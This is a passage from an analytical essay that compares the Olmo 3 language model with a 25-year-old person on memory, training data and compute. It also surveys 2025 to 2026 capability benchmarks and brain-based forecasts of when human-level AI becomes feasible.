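### What a person takes in and keeps

*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* uses a figure of 11.5 million words a year for the speech that a child in an American professional family hears, which makes about 290 million words by the age of 25. Olmo's training tokens come to roughly 4.4 trillion words, 15,000 times as many. Training Olmo took almost the same amount of computing as a lifetime of human learning, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP on Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

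| | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Person aged 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 4 MB of code (assumed) | up to 750 MB of genome |
| Storage capacity | 64 GB | 50 to 600 TB, from synapse counts |
| Words taken in | 4.4 trillion | 290 million heard |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Running compute | 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, at ten tokens a second | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |

The storage figures are the most misleading, because they measure how much could be stored rather than how much is. Psychologists can estimate the amount actually stored without counting synapses. In 1986 Thomas Landauer (not the physicist whose principle limits the energy of computing) used memory tests to estimate how many bits people must have kept to do as well as they did. One of his methods treats each remembered picture as a random code of b bits. If someone has studied 1,000 pictures, a new picture will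 seem familiar if its code matches one of the thousand, which has a probability of about 1,000 / 2^b. If the person wrongly recognises 6% of new pictures, b is about 14. Landauer's own estimates were between 10 and 14 bits per item.

Thomas Landauer estimated that a person retains about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports that people retained close to two bits a second whether the material was pictures, words or music. At that rate, a person who forgot nothing would accumulate 3 × 10⁹ bits over 70 years of 16-hour days.

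Tests like these miss what people know but cannot show in a test, such as how to keep their balance or recognise a voice, so Landauer's figure is best read as a minimum. He called his follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988).

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that the cortex stores at most about 10¹¹ bits. He guesses that at least a tenth of it mainly stores the kind of information that language models also store, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He estimates that tenth at 10¹⁰ bits from the size of language models, and multiplies by ten for the whole cortex. As a check, he notes that the total would mean permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years, which seems to him too high if anything. Because his figure is based on the size of language models, it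 isn't independent evidence of how people compare with them.

Byrnes's later ceiling of 10¹² bits is still hundreds of times smaller than estimates based on synapse counts. With 10¹¹ bits in 10¹⁴ synapses, each synapse would hold a thousandth of a bit. Merkle explains this by saying the brain is highly redundant, so a synapse can exist without adding to memory. Byrnes gives the example of the part of the cortex that first processes vision, which consists of hundreds of thousands of small columns, each processing its own patch of the scene. Each column has to learn separately to detect edges, whereas an image-recognition network can learn this once and reuse the same numbers everywhere. But this area is only 18 per cent of the cortex, and Byrnes has no equally neat explanation for the rest.

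He later suggested, more broadly, that a learner may use most of its capacity to track a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. The few ideas it comes to believe would take up far less capacity. This would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

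The same caution applies to Olmo, because a network with 32 billion random weights also fills 64 gigabytes but contains nothing learned. Karpathy mentions that companies often run finished models with 4 or 8 bits per weight, and at 4 bits Olmo would take up 16 gigabytes, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. Estimates for people range from 10⁹ to 10¹² bits, so these numbers don't show whether Olmo has learned more than an adult. Byrnes suspects that language models hold about 100 times as much language-related information as a person does.

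### How close the models are to human level

By November 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that generations of experts had failed to solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, and verified progress on the equations of fluid flow. AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that October. The best systems are much better at mathematics than most professionals.

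Paid work is a broader test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including architectural designs, games, animations and data analysis. The professionals who originally completed them spent a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026, compared with 17.9 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

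A model that fails on nearly three projects in five is not yet a general replacement for human professionals. Requiring a score of 100 per cent would be too strict, though, because a second freelancer would not always match the first. The index is also too easy in one way, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. Sutton's examples also left out slow feedback.

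Kelly and colleagues looked for the opposite kind of failure by writing questions that people find easy and that at least one leading model had got wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The final exam has 136 groups of four similar questions. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a group only if a model answers all four questions correctly four times each. On this score, the five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

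Individual testers answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, so the top models did better on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could answer 16 times without a mistake. If their errors were independent, they would do so only about a fifth of the time (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21), but the real rate is probably higher because someone who understands one question usually understands the next three. The exam shows that the models make a different kind of mistake, but not that people are more consistent than the best models.

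Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and most of these were miscounted objects or misjudged positions and directions. The testers found visual questions easiest and questions about arithmetic and symbols hardest, the reverse of the models' order. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses. Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina because he thought engineers had already written programs that did the retina's job, but vision is now one of the models' least reliable abilities.

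The best systems of December 2026 can reasonably count as human-level by Turing's standard of conversation, but they fall short of Carlsmith's standard, which covers every cognitive task the brain can do.

### A short learner with a long education

The small amount of computing power these models need is evidence against the view that machines must have a brain's worth of computing before they can do intellectual work. Olmo takes about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s to generate ten tokens a second, which is faster than speech. That is less than a hundredth of Moravec's estimate for the brain and about 1/1,600 of Carlsmith's. After additional training, a version of Olmo answered 78 per cent of the questions in a 2025 mathematics competition for strong school pupils, though it wrote out long chains of reasoning, which increased the computation needed for each answer. Chess is a more extreme case. By Byrnes's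 reckoning, a network with under 50 million weights can beat any person, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

So hardware that could run such programs existed years before the programs did. Developers lacked the method and the training compute. Going by arithmetic alone, the 1,024 processors that trained Olmo could afterwards run about 600,000 copies of it at ten tokens a second each. This is an example of a hardware surplus that training itself creates. Moravec and Kurzweil can fairly say that machines became capable in about the decade they had named, but the quantity they tracked was not the one that limited progress.

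The record is also evidence against Allen and Greaves's view. Researchers trained systems to find proofs without first working out how mathematicians find them. Nor did anyone produce the full account of visual analogy that von Neumann thought might fill thousands of volumes. Yet on the strict visual score in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra got 73.9 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 90.2, and Anthropic's Fable models went from 30.5 to 62.4 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Defenders of the view can point out that someone had to think of the transformer, and that the three-fifths of freelance projects AI systems still fail may need another new idea. Their case is weaker because progress on those projects has not stalled.

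The short-program view has stronger support. *nanochat* is about 75 times shorter than the 25 megabytes that Kurzweil allowed for the brain's design, and a similar program, scaled up, learns law, chemistry and programming. A program that learns much of human intellectual ability can therefore be short enough for one person to write. Before language models, supporters could only hope this was true, based on the size of the genome.

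But a short learner is not the same thing as a short program for a mind. Anyone with Olmo's code, its training text and the random seeds could in principle rebuild its weights, so

K(weights) ≤ |code| + |text| + |seeds| + c.

The text term is about 2 × 10¹³ bits and accounts for nearly all the information, so this limit is much looser than the 5 × 10¹¹ bits obtained by storing the weights. Billions of people wrote the text, and it is full of their explanations, arguments and worked solutions. A language model may be able to learn from it some of what a child's brain has built in, such as what to pay attention to or how to tell a cause from a coincidence. If so, *nanochat*'s length is a poor guide to the length of the brain's starting program, which has to work without trillions of words.

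The evidence from language models best supports the computing-power view. The code in *nanochat* and in Olmo does much the same thing, and most of the difference in ability comes from a larger network, more computing and better text. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, though the choice of text fits it less well, because people put their knowledge back in when they filter the text and add worked solutions. Olmo performed nearly as well as Qwen3 32B, a leading open model of the same size, with about a sixth of the training tokens. More computing also helps with some tasks more than others. When Kelly and colleagues cut the amount of reasoning that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its strict score on arithmetic and symbols fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but its score on vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8.

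### Why people need fewer words

A person becomes fluent with one fifteen-thousandth of the amount of language Olmo was trained on. Byrnes and others who expect a better learning method take this gap as a sign that one exists. The first reply is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and that counting this data makes them less efficient learners than Olmo. At Zheng and Meister's 10⁹ bits a second, the senses deliver 8 × 10¹⁷ bits in 25 years, which is 8,000 times as much as Olmo's training text at 17 bits a token.

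I would not put much weight on that reply, because blind people grow up just as intelligent without vision, which is by far the largest part of the sensory stream.

Evolution might have done some of the learning in advance, by supplying a better way of learning and some useful expectations about the world. Either would be part of a short program that nobody has written yet. Evolution could not have supplied anything like a trained language model, because the genome holds at most about a hundredth as many bits as Olmo's weights.

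People may need fewer words than language models to learn because their brains are larger and do more computing per word. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word a person hears, while Olmo's training used about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per word. That is some 10,000 times as much computing per word, though much of it is for seeing and moving. The brain also has about 3,000 times as many synapses as Olmo has weights, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example. Byrnes mentions a version of this argument, in which a network the size of the brain would ideally train for millions of years, but people die too soon. He doubts that this is most of the explanation, partly because he thinks the brain's useful memory is much smaller than its synapse count.

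The comparison also overstates people's advantage, because Olmo's training text covers far more subjects than anyone could study. For most of the period, text was plentiful and computing was expensive, so developers looked for methods that saved computing rather than text.

The gap is good evidence that a learner can manage with much less data, but weak evidence that it would need less computing, since Olmo and a 25-year-old have used about the same amount. A method that needs less data would matter most where examples are scarce, as in work whose results take years to appear. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage over AI is working out how to do something they don't yet know how to do. One finding in *Humanity's First Exam* fits this. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle, or accepted a false premise, without accounting for a changed detail.

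### Past one lifetime of computing

Olmo's training compute matches the lifetime figure almost exactly, but Olmo is not human-level. The largest training runs have used much more compute. If they grew 3.6-fold a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, they would have reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, or 200 times the lifetime figure.

This rules out the simplest brain comparison, in which the amount of computing a brain does in a lifetime is enough whatever the method. Cotra never relied on that version, and Olmo supports her decision to add a large multiplier. But a forecaster who is free to choose the multiplier can fit almost any outcome, so the comparison is of little use for estimating when human-level AI becomes feasible unless someone can measure the inefficiency separately.

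Whether any training run has used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs have only just passed. If simulating each neuron requires the model of Spieler and colleagues, a lifetime takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and if it requires the seven-layer network, a lifetime takes 2 × 10³⁰. If either of these higher figures is right, no training run has yet matched a lifetime.

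The comparison did better as a rough guide to scale. Cotra's anchors ran from a human lifetime (10²⁴ FLOP) to all of evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP), a range of 17 orders of magnitude. Systems that prove famous conjectures and complete two-fifths of freelance projects appeared within two or three orders of magnitude of the lifetime anchor. If the abilities they still lack take another thousandfold increase in computing, the total will be about 10²⁹ FLOP, a trillion times less than the evolution anchor.
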